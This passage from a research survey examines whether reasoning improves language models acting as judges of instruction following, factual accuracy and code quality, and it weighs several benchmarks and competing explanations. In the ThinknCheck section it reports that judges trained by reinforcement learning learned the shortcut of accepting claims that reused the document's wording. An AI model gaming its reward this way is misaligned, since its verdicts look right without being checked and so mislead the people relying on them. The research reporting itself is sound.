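Comparing the same model with and without reasoning avoids most of these problems. Lee and colleagues did this for four models on MCJudgeBench, where people labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or unmet. The judges saw all of an instruction's constraints at once and had to return only their verdicts, so the models judging without reasoning couldn't reason in a written explanation instead.

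| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Verdicts that varied across five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 → 80.9 | 0.592 → 0.616 | 9.5 → 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 → 82.8 | 0.607 → 0.637 | 5.7 → 5.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 → 84.8 | 0.585 → 0.603 | 2.9 → 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5 → 83.6 | 0.518 → 0.569 | 7.4 → 14.8 |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 in all four models, although accuracy fell in Flash-Lite. Macro-F1 is the better measure here because most of the labels are "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right most of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.31. Flash-Lite probably reported more faults when it reasoned, including some that weren't there.

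But the gains are small. Because there are so few "partly met" labels, one more correct verdict can raise macro-F1 by about 0.01. If reasoning made no difference, all four scores would rise by chance about one time in sixteen.

Reasoning also made three of the four judges less consistent when they repeated the same judgment. Haiku's verdicts varied on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and on 14.1% with it, even though its accuracy improved. A longer chain of reasoning has more points at which repeated runs can diverge, which may be enough to change the verdict on a borderline constraint.

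MCJudgeBench classifies constraints by type, but Lee and colleagues report only consistency by type, not how much reasoning improved accuracy on each. When they reworded the prompt or the response without changing the right answer, several judges changed their verdicts most often on whether a response was faithful to a supplied text. Verdicts on surface features were generally more consistent. Consistency doesn't show where reasoning helped, since a judge can be consistently wrong about a word count, for example. Accuracy by type would be imprecise anyway, because only 51 of the constraints concern style, so a single verdict would change accuracy on that type by about 2 percentage points.

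Wen and colleagues also switched reasoning off in two models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.6. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each judge's ranking of several responses to the same instruction matched the human-based ranking. When the judges assessed responses against a list of constraints, reasoning raised tau from 0.253 to 0.285 for Qwen3 and from 0.284 to 0.422 for GLM, compared with 0.755 for people.

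These results show that reasoning can help with instruction following when the model stays the same. Because the comparison covers the whole benchmark, it doesn't show whether reasoning helps more with hard constraints.

The gain was smaller in *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations. To choose a judge for it, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues had two models write some answers that followed a constraint and others that broke it. Qwen3-235B-Instruct classified 91.5% of the answers correctly, and the separately trained Thinking version classified 93.2% correctly. If the difference is due to reasoning, reasoning removed about a fifth of the errors.

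Almost all of that improvement came on answers meant to follow the constraint, where accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.9%. On answers meant to break it, the direct judge was already right 98.1% of the time. Deliberate violations are usually easy to spot, so reasoning could add little. Some of the remaining errors may come from mislabeled answers, because a model told to follow a constraint sometimes fails, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of the answers by hand.

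SEQUOR can't provide a value for D because it had already removed constraints on which three model judges often disagreed, such as "Write a creative response." One of the three was Qwen3-235B-Instruct, so the filter also favoured constraints that were easy for the direct judge. At least one matter of taste remained, a requirement that all responses be "snarky".

### One criterion or the whole list

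Pan and colleagues tested the criterion-focus prediction that reasoning helps more when the judge has the whole list of criteria than when it has one criterion at a time. Two models judged the criteria one at a time or as a list, and gave either only a verdict or a rationale and then a verdict. The figures are balanced accuracies in per cent.

| Judge | One criterion at a time | Whole list |
|---|---|---|
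| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.0 → 77.4 (+8.4) | 61.0 → 69.9 (+9.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 → 82.2 (+6.7) | 63.4 → 70.4 (+7.0) |

The rationale helped by almost the same amount whether the criteria came one at a time or as a whole list. But it removed a slightly smaller share of errors with the whole list, 23% compared with 27% for Qwen and 19% compared with 27% for GPT-4.1.

Judging criteria separately improved accuracy by 7 to 12 points, whether or not the judge wrote a rationale. So criteria in a list seem to interfere with each other, and writing a rationale did not remove the interference. This is evidence against the criterion-focus explanation, at least for short rationales. Longer reasoning might still let a judge consider each criterion properly.

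The GPT-4.1 result is less reliable because GPT-4.1 was one of the four models whose agreement settled the labels for the easier items. Those models judged one criterion at a time and gave a rationale, the same condition in which GPT-4.1 then scored best. Its measured gain from a rationale on single criteria is therefore probably too high, and a fairer test might have shown a larger gain with the list.

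Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling, but its results are mixed. On the easier items, the rationale added more with the list (11.2 points) than without it (8.3), as criterion-focus predicts. On the harder items, it added less with the list (8.7 points) than without it (11.8).

The matched pairs in IF-RewardBench offer another test, because the judges assessed responses against a list of constraints and also compared whole responses without the list. Without it, they had to find the constraints in the instruction themselves, so a habit of attending to each one should have been especially useful. But reasoning raised GLM-4.6's tau by only 0.017 without the list, compared with 0.138 with it. For Qwen3-32B, the gains were 0.023 without the list and 0.032 with it.

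Comparing whole responses differs from checking a list in other ways, so this result doesn't rule out criterion-focus. But it suggests that reasoning helps a judge more with checking a known constraint than with remembering to check it.

### Counting or practice

The own-solution explanation predicts little gain on counting, yet o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b both did better on quantity limits than the direct judges. QwQ's lead on hard constraints is also evidence against it. The explanation may still account for much of the gain on mathematics, but it explains little of the gain on this task.

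Step-execution fits the results better. The largest gain in both RubricEval pairs was on ordering, such as whether a list of books runs from oldest to newest. To check this, a judge has to find every date and compare each with the next, and missing one book can change the verdict. The number of items of each type varies widely, so a large gain on one type could be partly luck, but ordering came first in both pairs.

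Related evidence comes from models that write responses instead of judging them. Senthil Kumar ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but its effect depended on the type of constraint. With reasoning, the models did 5.3 points better on constraints that involve counting or coordinating parts of the answer, but 8.5 points worse on those that depend on exact local form, where one stray comma is a failure.

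Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason to doubt the split. But the same pattern across the groups then appeared in all four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan. Those models gained between 10.6 and 20.1 points on counting and coordination.

Every constraint in IFEval is checkable, so checkability cannot explain why reasoning helped with some constraints and hurt with others. The harm may not carry over to judges, because much of it disappeared when Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, and a judge evaluates a text whose length is already fixed. The benefit to counting is more likely to carry over, because a writer and a judge both have to count.

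Senthil Kumar also measured how closely each model's reasoning related to the constraint it was supposed to meet. On counting and coordination, this relevance barely correlated with success (about 0.02). A model can restate a 100-word limit several times without counting the words. The result favours step-execution over criterion-focus, although the relevance scores came from a model trained to rank search results, which may not distinguish mentioning a limit from checking it.

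Training-match remains a serious alternative. Constraints that a program can check also make convenient training tasks, because the program can supply the reward. Peng and colleagues note that Tulu 3, an openly documented model, had already received this kind of training on hard constraints but not on soft ones. If the developers of QwQ and o3-mini did the same, their models would have practised meeting word limits, and probably learned to count words by doing so, but would not have had similar practice with tone.

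A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by inventing constraints that are unlikely to appear in any training set, such as requiring every fourth sentence to contain exactly two words that end in "n." If step-execution is right, reasoning should help with these too, and help more as the text gets longer. If training-match is right, reasoning should help little unless counting skill carries over from more familiar limits. A model trained only on soft constraints would be a better test. Peng and colleagues' method could be adapted to train one, since it already uses a reasoning judge to reward responses for meeting soft constraints.

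## Judging the factual accuracy of long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, and a judge has to check each one against a document, a web page or its own memory. The answer also reflects choices about what to include and emphasise, which a judge can't check against a document.

### From one answer to many claims

The usual approach is to split the answer into separate claims and check them one at a time. Two early examples are FActScore (2023), which measured the share of an answer's facts that a knowledge source supported, and SAFE (2024), which looked up each fact with a web search. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) adapted SAFE to compare two answers. One of its test questions asks what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and the two answers show what each step involves.

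| Step | In the Pisa answers | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | One sentence gives both a starting date and an architect | The text, though people may split it more or less finely |
| Make each claim self-contained | "The project was interrupted" must name the project | The text |
| Decide which claims need checking | Visitor numbers have little to do with the question | Judgment |
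| Find evidence | Look up how many storeys the tower has | A search, though a better source may always exist |
| Compare claim with evidence | One answer says nine storeys, the other eight | The evidence |
| Weigh the whole answer | A wrong storey count may matter less than a wrong architectural style | Judgment |

Claims that are not self-contained are hard to check. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. One claim was "This is not considered overpopulation," which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. They used a model to screen the claims and discarded about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or unverifiable.

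SAFE skips claims that are irrelevant to the question. Findeis and colleagues check every claim and let the judge decide at the end which ones matter most.

Claim-by-claim checking doesn't reveal omissions. An answer could get every date right without mentioning Romanesque architecture, the style both Pisa answers name as the inspiration. A checker can catch this only if it has a list of what a good answer should contain, and deciding what belongs on that list takes judgment.

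Many benchmarks supply one claim and one document, so they test only the comparison step. Even that step can be difficult, since judges gave inconsistent verdicts on faithfulness in MCJudgeBench.

### What a judge can recall

Testing a judge with and without evidence helps to separate the own-solution explanation from the step-execution explanation. Without evidence, the judge has to recall the fact from memory, which is the simplest way to produce its own solution and takes few steps. With evidence, it doesn't need to recall the fact but may have to combine several passages.

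Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has learned, but it cannot supply one the model never learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually complete it in its original context, and as known if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but did not otherwise know. Less often, reasoning helped models answer questions about facts they did not seem to have stored, perhaps by educated guessing.

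*Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two reasons for the improvement. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Neither involves a long check, so a reasoning gain on claims without evidence is weak support for step-execution, even when the judge has written a great deal.

These findings also narrow the earlier prediction that reasoning would add little when a claim comes without evidence. That prediction still holds for facts the model never learned, but it may not hold for facts the model has stored and has difficulty retrieving.

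A judge may gain less from reasoning than these figures suggest, because it reads the claim and doesn't have to produce it. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to name the band that first played at a given club when they had learned the fact starting from the band, but had no such trouble recognising the right answer in a multiple-choice list. Judging a stated claim is closer to recognition, which may be one reason reasoning added so little on the knowledge questions in *Reasoning Is Not Free*.

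Training may also limit how much reasoning helps. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of models that already reason. GPT-OSS-20B's recall rose by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions, but the models did not improve on mathematics. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning had already taught them to reason well for mathematics but not for recalling facts. This fits training-match, although the improvements are small.

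### A longer prompt and a web search

Findeis and colleagues tested how well judges notice factual errors in long answers. They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions and planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, in one answer of each pair. GPT-4o then chose the better answer, with either a short prompt or a much longer one that told it to write its own answer first. In the search condition, a program split both answers into claims, used a model to check each claim against web results, and gave the judge the findings.

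| Prompt | GPT-4o alone | With claim-by-claim search |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 63% | 81% |
| Long | 78% | 80% |

The longer prompt alone raised accuracy by 15 points, almost as much as search did. This fits the own-solution explanation, since a judge that writes its own account of the tower may recall how many storeys it has. But the longer prompt also contained more detailed instructions, so writing an answer may not explain the whole gain.

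The two search figures come from almost the same system, which fell back on the original prompt for only about 2% of the pairs. Search therefore beat the long prompt by 2 or 3 points, but with 100 pairs, each figure is uncertain by 8 or 9 points, so the test can't show whether search adds anything to a good prompt. GPT-4o could probably judge many of the facts without search, and search might help more on obscure subjects.

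The claim-by-claim procedure seems to matter as much as the search. GPT-4o's accuracy did not notably improve on any of the datasets when it had search and code tools without the procedure. With the procedure, running code raised the long-prompt judge's accuracy on programming contest solutions from 38% to 72%.

Human annotators chose the answer without planted errors 77% of the time when they did not call a tie. The way the answers were written may have influenced them. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings of truthfulness depended partly on how assertive a response sounded. Similarly, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality* that weaker AI judges accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with reasoning.

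### Supplying the source

Evidence matters much more when the judge has to decide whether an answer agrees with a particular document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages, one of which gave a price range, but it answered that the passages did not settle the cost. A judge missed this error in all three attempts when it saw only the answer, but caught it when it also had the passages.

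They repeated the comparison on 1,100 labelled claims with three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Without the documents, balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, and a judge that cost at least ten times as much as another was hardly better. With the documents, balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795.

Kumar and colleagues did not vary reasoning, so their results don't show whether it helps more with evidence or without. They do suggest when own-solution reasoning might do harm. On one set of questions with a single correct answer, a judge that saw only the answer wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers. When it also saw the question, it flagged 54%. Their interpretation is that the question prompted the judge to form its own belief about the answer, which it then used as a reference. (The two prompts also differed in wording, which may account for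 some of the change.)

Giving the judge a reference answer helped on those questions but not on news summaries. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a good human-written summary, apparently because it treated facts missing from that summary as errors. Two good summaries can include different facts, so a reasoning judge that wrote its own summary and compared it with the one being judged might make the same mistake. Having the judge write its own answer first therefore seems a poor strategy for long answers that can be good in many ways.

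The judge had less trouble finding the evidence. On one set of answers written from retrieved passages, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by at most 5 points. If most of these claims depend on a few neighbouring sentences, checking them takes few steps, and step-execution would predict only a modest gain from reasoning.

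### Turning reasoning off one stage at a time

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) offers the most detailed evidence on where reasoning helps. The system uses Qwen3-4B to check real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, taken from the AVeriTeC dataset. The model plans web searches, summarises what each article says about the claim, combines the summaries into one analysis, and gives a verdict of supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence.

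On 100 randomly chosen claims, accuracy was 75% with reasoning on in every stage and 54% with it off in every stage. The table shows the results of changing one stage at a time.

| Stage | Reasoning off in this stage only | Reasoning on in this stage only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning searches | 71% | 59% |
| Summarising each article | 66% | 60% |
| Combining the evidence | 72% | 60% |
| Giving the verdict | 65% | 61% |

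Removing reasoning hurt most in the verdict stage (10 points) and in summarising (9 points). But with only 100 claims, these differences are very uncertain. If we treat the runs as separate samples, the 95% interval is about 8 to 34 points for the overall 21-point gain and about −3 to 23 points for the 10-point loss. Comparing the runs claim by claim would probably narrow both intervals. Even so, the gap between the most and least important stages is only seven claims, which is too few for a reliable ranking.

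Only the verdict stage involves judging in the sense used so far. Reasoning in the earlier stages improves the material the judge reads. Reasoning at the verdict stage therefore adds 10 points when the other stages also use reasoning and 7 points when they don't, well below the headline figure of 21.

Accuracy is also a doubtful measure here. In the full development set of 500 claims, 61% are labelled "refuted," so a system that always gave that verdict would beat the version without reasoning, which may have chosen the rarer verdicts too often. The prompts may also have put that version at a disadvantage, because Putta and colleagues designed them for Qwen3 with reasoning on. They suggest that this is why OpenAI's o4-mini, itself a reasoning model, scored only 67% in the same system.

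For comparison, the paper cites an accuracy of 52% for Qwen3-4B with no evidence, a figure from an earlier paper that used a different sample. If the model was not reasoning in that test, web evidence added only about 2 points without reasoning, and the model needed reasoning to use what it found. That would fit step-execution well. If it was reasoning, the figures instead show that evidence adds about 23 points to a reasoning judge, but they don't show how much reasoning helps without evidence. A better test would run all four combinations of reasoning and evidence on the same claims.

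### Training a small model to compare

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, studied the comparison step alone. They trained a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on about 24,000 claims, each with a document, a verdict and a short chain of reasoning that GPT-4o mini had written. They trained a second copy on the same data without the reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracies in per cent on a general test set and on scientific claims. It includes MiniCheck, an existing 7-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict without explanation.

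| Model | General claims | Scientific claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, verdict only | 55.7 | – |
| Gemma 3, told to reason step by step | 51.4 | – |
| Trained without reasoning | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| Trained with reasoning (ThinknCheck) | 78.1 | 64.7 |
| MiniCheck | 77.4 | 50.0 |

The same small model did worse when it reasoned without training for the task and far better when it reasoned after training, as training-match predicts. A less specific explanation is that a model this small reasons badly about almost everything until it is trained to reason.

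The 20.6-point gap between the two trained versions probably overstates the benefit of reasoning. A judge that had learned nothing would have a balanced accuracy of about 50% on scientific claims, yet the version without reasoning scored 21.7%. Something may have gone wrong with it, such as giving answers in a format the scoring program could not parse. MiniCheck's 77.4% also shows that a model can learn to make these comparisons without writing reasoning, though MiniCheck is larger and was trained on different data. The reasoning version was also trained on thousands of explanations by a stronger model, which gave it much more to learn from than verdicts alone.

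A test on arithmetic further supports the training-match explanation. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into claims, half of them true. ThinknCheck reasoned before every verdict but judged only 52.2% of the claims correctly, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 61.0% after they added 398 of these arithmetic claims and 614 scientific ones to the training data. So reasoning learned on text comparison did not carry over to calculation. The step-execution explanation could also account for this if the model was too weak to carry out the steps. Arithmetic mistakes made up 43% of its errors on these claims.

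Reinforcement learning alone was not enough either. When Rao and colleagues used it to reward correct verdicts in the right format, the untrained model fell to 52.6% on general claims and the trained one to 74.2%. Both learned the shortcut of accepting claims that reused the document's wording.

MiniCheck's weaknesses suggest that the number of steps matters as well. Seo and colleagues found that it trailed OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, most noticeably on two benchmarks where the judge often has to combine several pieces of evidence. Training a small model on artificial examples of this kind improved its results on those benchmarks. The gap between MiniCheck and o1 favours step-execution, though o1's other advantages could explain part of it. The improvement from training favours training-match.

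### Errors in fact-checking labels

Fact-checking labels look more reliable than labels for tone, but many are wrong or debatable. After their initial screening, Seo and colleagues had four models check the remaining 1,749 examples and picked out 344 on which a model disputed the label and gave a convincing explanation. People then inspected those 344 and found that 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). The models were clearly at fault in only the other 68.

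*DeepFact* (2026) reports a similar rate for another benchmark. A fact-checking agent disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and manual inspection suggested that 32 of those disagreements came from wrong labels or ambiguous claims. Both rates could be too low, because people inspected only the labels that a model had disputed.

Correcting the labels directly tests the noisy-label explanation. Seo and colleagues scored two ordinary models and versions of them that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The figures are macro-F1 scores in per cent.

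| Models compared | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → reasoning version | 66.9 → 69.7 (+2.8) | 78.1 → 81.7 (+3.6) |
| Qwen2.5 32B → reasoning version | 68.9 → 70.8 (+1.9) | 81.2 → 82.9 (+1.7) |

All four scores rose by 11 or 12 points after the correction, but the gaps between the ordinary and reasoning versions hardly changed, so noisy labels don't explain the small gains from reasoning on this task. The gains may be small because the prompt seems to have led the ordinary models to write out some reasoning too.

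### Numbers that cannot be right

A judge can detect some factual errors without outside evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) describe an analyst who uses 2,400 customer accounts to report that 75% of customers stay, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. That interval is impossibly narrow, since a sample of that size gives roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. When six models reviewed such claims on their own, each identified this flaw at least 95% of the time.

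The models then read a workplace discussion in which the analyst and three other sources gave different figures. After reading it, they had to make their own estimate. The models relied on the analyst nearly as much when the statistics were impossible as when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley ran four of the models with reasoning on and off, and none distinguished valid from impossible statistics better with reasoning on.

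The models could do the calculation but usually didn't start the check. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in only 15% of its reasoning, and in about two-thirds of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. Reasoning may let a judge carry out a long check, as step-execution holds, without making it more likely to notice that a check is needed. This is also some evidence against criterion-focus, but it is limited because the models were combining sources to reach an estimate and hadn't been asked to grade anything.

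Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the analyst from 0 (the estimate follows the other sources) to 1 (it follows the analyst). A checklist of the kinds of flaw to look for lowered Opus 4.5's reliance from 0.67 to 0.28 when the numbers were impossible, and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. The drop was about twice as large for the impossible numbers, although Pradhan and Goley describe the checklist's effect across models as blanket scepticism. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed its reliance on the impossible numbers.

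One explanation for the missing checks is training. Pradhan and Goley examined the OLMo 3 models at successive stages of training. By the end of reinforcement learning on verifiable problems, the models were better at recognising an unsuitable statistical method but still almost unable to discount impossible numbers. They argue that such problems teach a model to reason from the quantities it receives without questioning them.

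### Consistency, relevance and style

Judging a whole answer also involves relevance and style. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models as judges of news summaries on four qualities. Consistency means the summary agrees with the article, which a judge can check by comparing the two. Relevance means the summary selects the important content. The table shows how much closer the reasoning model's scores were to human ratings than those of its non-reasoning counterpart, measured by Kendall's tau.

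| Models compared | Consistency | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | +0.234 | −0.143 | −0.081 | −0.199 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → R1 version | +0.091 | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.067 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 version | −0.065 | −0.115 | −0.107 | +0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 version | −0.061 | −0.236 | +0.027 | +0.054 |
| GPT-4o mini → o3-mini | −0.188 | −0.059 | +0.161 | +0.048 |

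The first two rows show an extreme contrast between checkable and uncheckable criteria, with the reasoning model doing better on consistency and worse on everything else. The last row shows nearly the reverse. The average change in consistency across the five pairs is almost exactly zero.

None of these is a matched pair, which matters for the OpenAI comparison. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high changed its agreement with people by no more than 0.005 on any of the four qualities. The large differences between o3-mini and GPT-4o mini therefore probably come from something other than the amount of reasoning, although even low effort involves some reasoning.

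Relevance is the only quality on which all five reasoning models did worse. Judging relevance means deciding what mattered in the article, which is much like the final step of weighing an answer. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning brings in irrelevant considerations, but it could also be a side effect of the training that turned these models into reasoning models.

More reasoning effort did help o3-mini judge translations when the prompt told it to find errors and rate their severity. Its correlation with human scores rose from 0.471 to 0.577 for English to German and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese to English, but barely changed for Hebrew to English. Finding errors means comparing two texts phrase by phrase, so these gains fit the step-execution explanation. But DeepSeek-R1 did worse than V3 on the first two language pairs, so reasoning does not reliably improve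 this kind of comparison.

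## Judging the quality of code

A programmer who reviews a change to a program wants to know whether it works. They also check whether it is fast and secure, whether it does what the request asked, and whether colleagues will be able to understand and maintain it. The table lists these criteria from most to least checkable. (Maintainers are the people who run a software project and decide which changes to accept.)

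| Criterion | What settles it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Running the tests | The tests may miss a bug |
| Speed and memory use | Measuring both while the program runs | Results vary with the machine and the input |
| Security | A working attack proves a flaw | No single check proves there is none |
| Meeting the stated requirements | Comparing the code with the request | The request may be ambiguous |
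| Readability | Readers' opinions | Competent programmers disagree |
| Fit with the project | The maintainers' opinions | Many conventions are unwritten |

Code tools helped Findeis and colleagues' judge a lot on contest solutions because a judge that can run code has less to work out for itself. Most of the judges below could only read the code.

### Why correctness is hard to interpret

The matched pairs in *Reasoning Is Not Free* gained much of their accuracy on correctness, but correctness is also the criterion from which we can learn least about the cause. Suppose a function should return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and a response sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. Given 3, 5 and 5, it returns 5 instead of 3.

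A reasoning judge could find this bug in at least three ways. It could write its own function, which removes duplicates first, and notice the difference. It could trace the response's code on a list with a repeated number. Or it could recognise a mistake it met many times in training. All three would lead to the same verdict, so we can't use the verdict to distinguish between the own-solution, step-execution and training-match explanations.

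### Choosing the correct program

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of responses to programming contest problems. One response in each pair was right and the other wrong. The pairs cover three tasks:

- In code generation, the judge chooses between two programs written to solve a problem.
- In code repair, it sees a broken program with its error message and chooses between two attempted fixes.
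- In test generation, it sees only the problem and two proposed test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and chooses the case whose output is right.

Every judge saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the reasoning judge's lead over a related direct judge, in percentage points.

| Models compared | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → 3.7 Sonnet | +8.0 | +5.0 | +12.5 |
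| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash | +23.9 | +19.1 | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +8.2 | +8.4 | +14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B → QwQ-32B | +18.0 | +17.0 | +22.6 |

The reasoning judges scored higher in every comparison, while the direct judges scored between 51% and 66%, in some cases barely better than guessing. However, none of these is a matched pair, which can greatly affect the size of the lead. The two Qwen rows use the same direct judge and two reasoning models of the same size, yet the lead on code generation is more than twice as large in one row as in the other.

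Qwen2.5-Coder trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, including a great deal of source code, but chose the right program only 58.9% of the time. Familiarity with code is therefore not enough to judge it well. This result doesn't count against the training-match explanation, which concerns practice at *reasoning* about code.

Jiang and colleagues told most of the judges, including the direct ones in the table, to write their own answer before comparing the responses. The direct judges still did much worse, even though they had a solution to compare against. This would be strong evidence against the own-solution explanation if both kinds of judge wrote equally good solutions, but the reasoning judges probably wrote better ones. Giving every judge a correct program would show whether better solutions explain the gap.

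Test generation offers a rough check on training-match. Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges find it the hardest task partly because models see it less often in training. If so, training-match predicts a smaller gain from reasoning on test generation than on the other tasks. But in three of the four comparisons, test generation had both the largest gain and the largest share of errors removed. I think this is only weak evidence against training-match, because solving contest problems, which models practise heavily, also involves working out what a program should output.

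The benchmark can't show whether reasoning helps more on difficult code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat 3.5 Sonnet by 17.3 points on "easy" code generation and trailed it by 0.7 on "hard." But Jiang and colleagues set difficulty by how many of the top judges got each pair right, and the top judges in their results all reason. An "easy" pair is therefore one that reasoning judges tend to get right, so the labeling method partly explains the large lead on those pairs.

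### The same model after different training

Comparing four of the reasoning judges comes closer to a controlled test of the effect of training, because other developers trained three of them from the fourth, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for different purposes. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Judge | Further training | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.2 | 69.0 | 61.0 |
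| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Solving mathematics, then code problems | 72.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Writing code | 65.9 | 68.5 | 63.5 |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging responses | 65.5 | 67.8 | 56.0 |

Practice at judging did not help overall, and on test generation it seems to have hurt. Jiang and colleagues suspect that data for training judges contains too little code, which would fit training-match. (RM-R1 also used its developers' own prompt, so part of the difference may come from that.)

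DeepCoder's results are harder to explain by training-match. It was trained to reason about code but hardly improved as a judge of code, while AceReason, which was trained on mathematics first, improved by 5 to 14 points. The mathematics training may have enabled AceReason to carry out longer calculations, as the step-execution explanation suggests, or to solve more of the problems. The two models' training methods also differed in ways unrelated to subject matter.

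### Speed, memory, readability and security

*CodeJudgeBench* covers only correctness. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs that covers five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. They used it to test reward models, which are judges whose scores developers use to train other models. Most reward models are direct judges that output only a number, with no text.

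The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three score-only judges and of R3, which reasons before it scores. The versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, R3 and Themis-RM tested are all built on Qwen3-8B. Paul and colleagues trained Themis-RM themselves, on more than 350,000 pairs covering all five criteria.

| Judge | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
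| Athene-RM, 70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis-RM, 8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| R3, 8B (reasons first) | 52.9 | 39.9 | 29.1 | 27.2 | 29.4 |

All three score-only judges did worst on speed, although it is one of the most checkable criteria and most of its labels come from timed runs. They did better on readability. A lack of right answers therefore does not explain why some criteria are harder for these judges than others.

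R3, in the last row, scores 34 points below Skywork on correctness and 48 below on readability, but this gap may not mean that reasoning harms judgment. Scores this far below 50% point to ties, as in Peng and colleagues' pilot. R3 writes its score for each program as text, so two similar programs easily receive the same one. A judge that tied on 60% of pairs and got two-thirds of the rest right would have an accuracy of 27%. Paul and colleagues also blame the coarseness of written scores. *CodeJudgeBench* supports this interpretation, since between 37% and 60% of comparisons ended in a tie when ten reasoning judges scored programs one at a time.

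*Themis* doesn't compare matched judges with and without reasoning, so it can't show how much reasoning helps on any criterion. Its benchmark already has the labels needed for a fair test, in which both judges would choose directly between the two programs.

Paul and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one proposed earlier for training-match, except that their judges don't reason. They trained each of several copies of the 8B model on a single criterion. The copy trained on correctness scored 90.3% on correctness and 62.3% on readability, while the copy trained on readability scored 76.6% on correctness and 71.1% on readability. On each of the five criteria, the copy trained on that criterion scored highest. Existing judges may therefore be weak outside correctness largely because nobody trained them for anything else. If score-only judging depends this much on training, reasoning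 about code quality may too.

The results also limit how much noisy labels can explain. Most readability labels come from GitHub changes that a project accepted and that several models agreed were meant to improve the code's style. The label treats the new version as better. Although each label rests only on one developer's opinion and a reviewer's consent, the largest Themis model, with 32 billion parameters, matched 87.6% of them, so at most about 12% can be wrong at random. Errors at that rate would shrink a measured gain by about a quarter.

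This limit applies only to random errors. Themis-RM learned from changes that Paul and colleagues collected and filtered in the same way, though from different projects. It may therefore have learned what such changes typically look like as well as what makes code readable.

### Models that reject correct code

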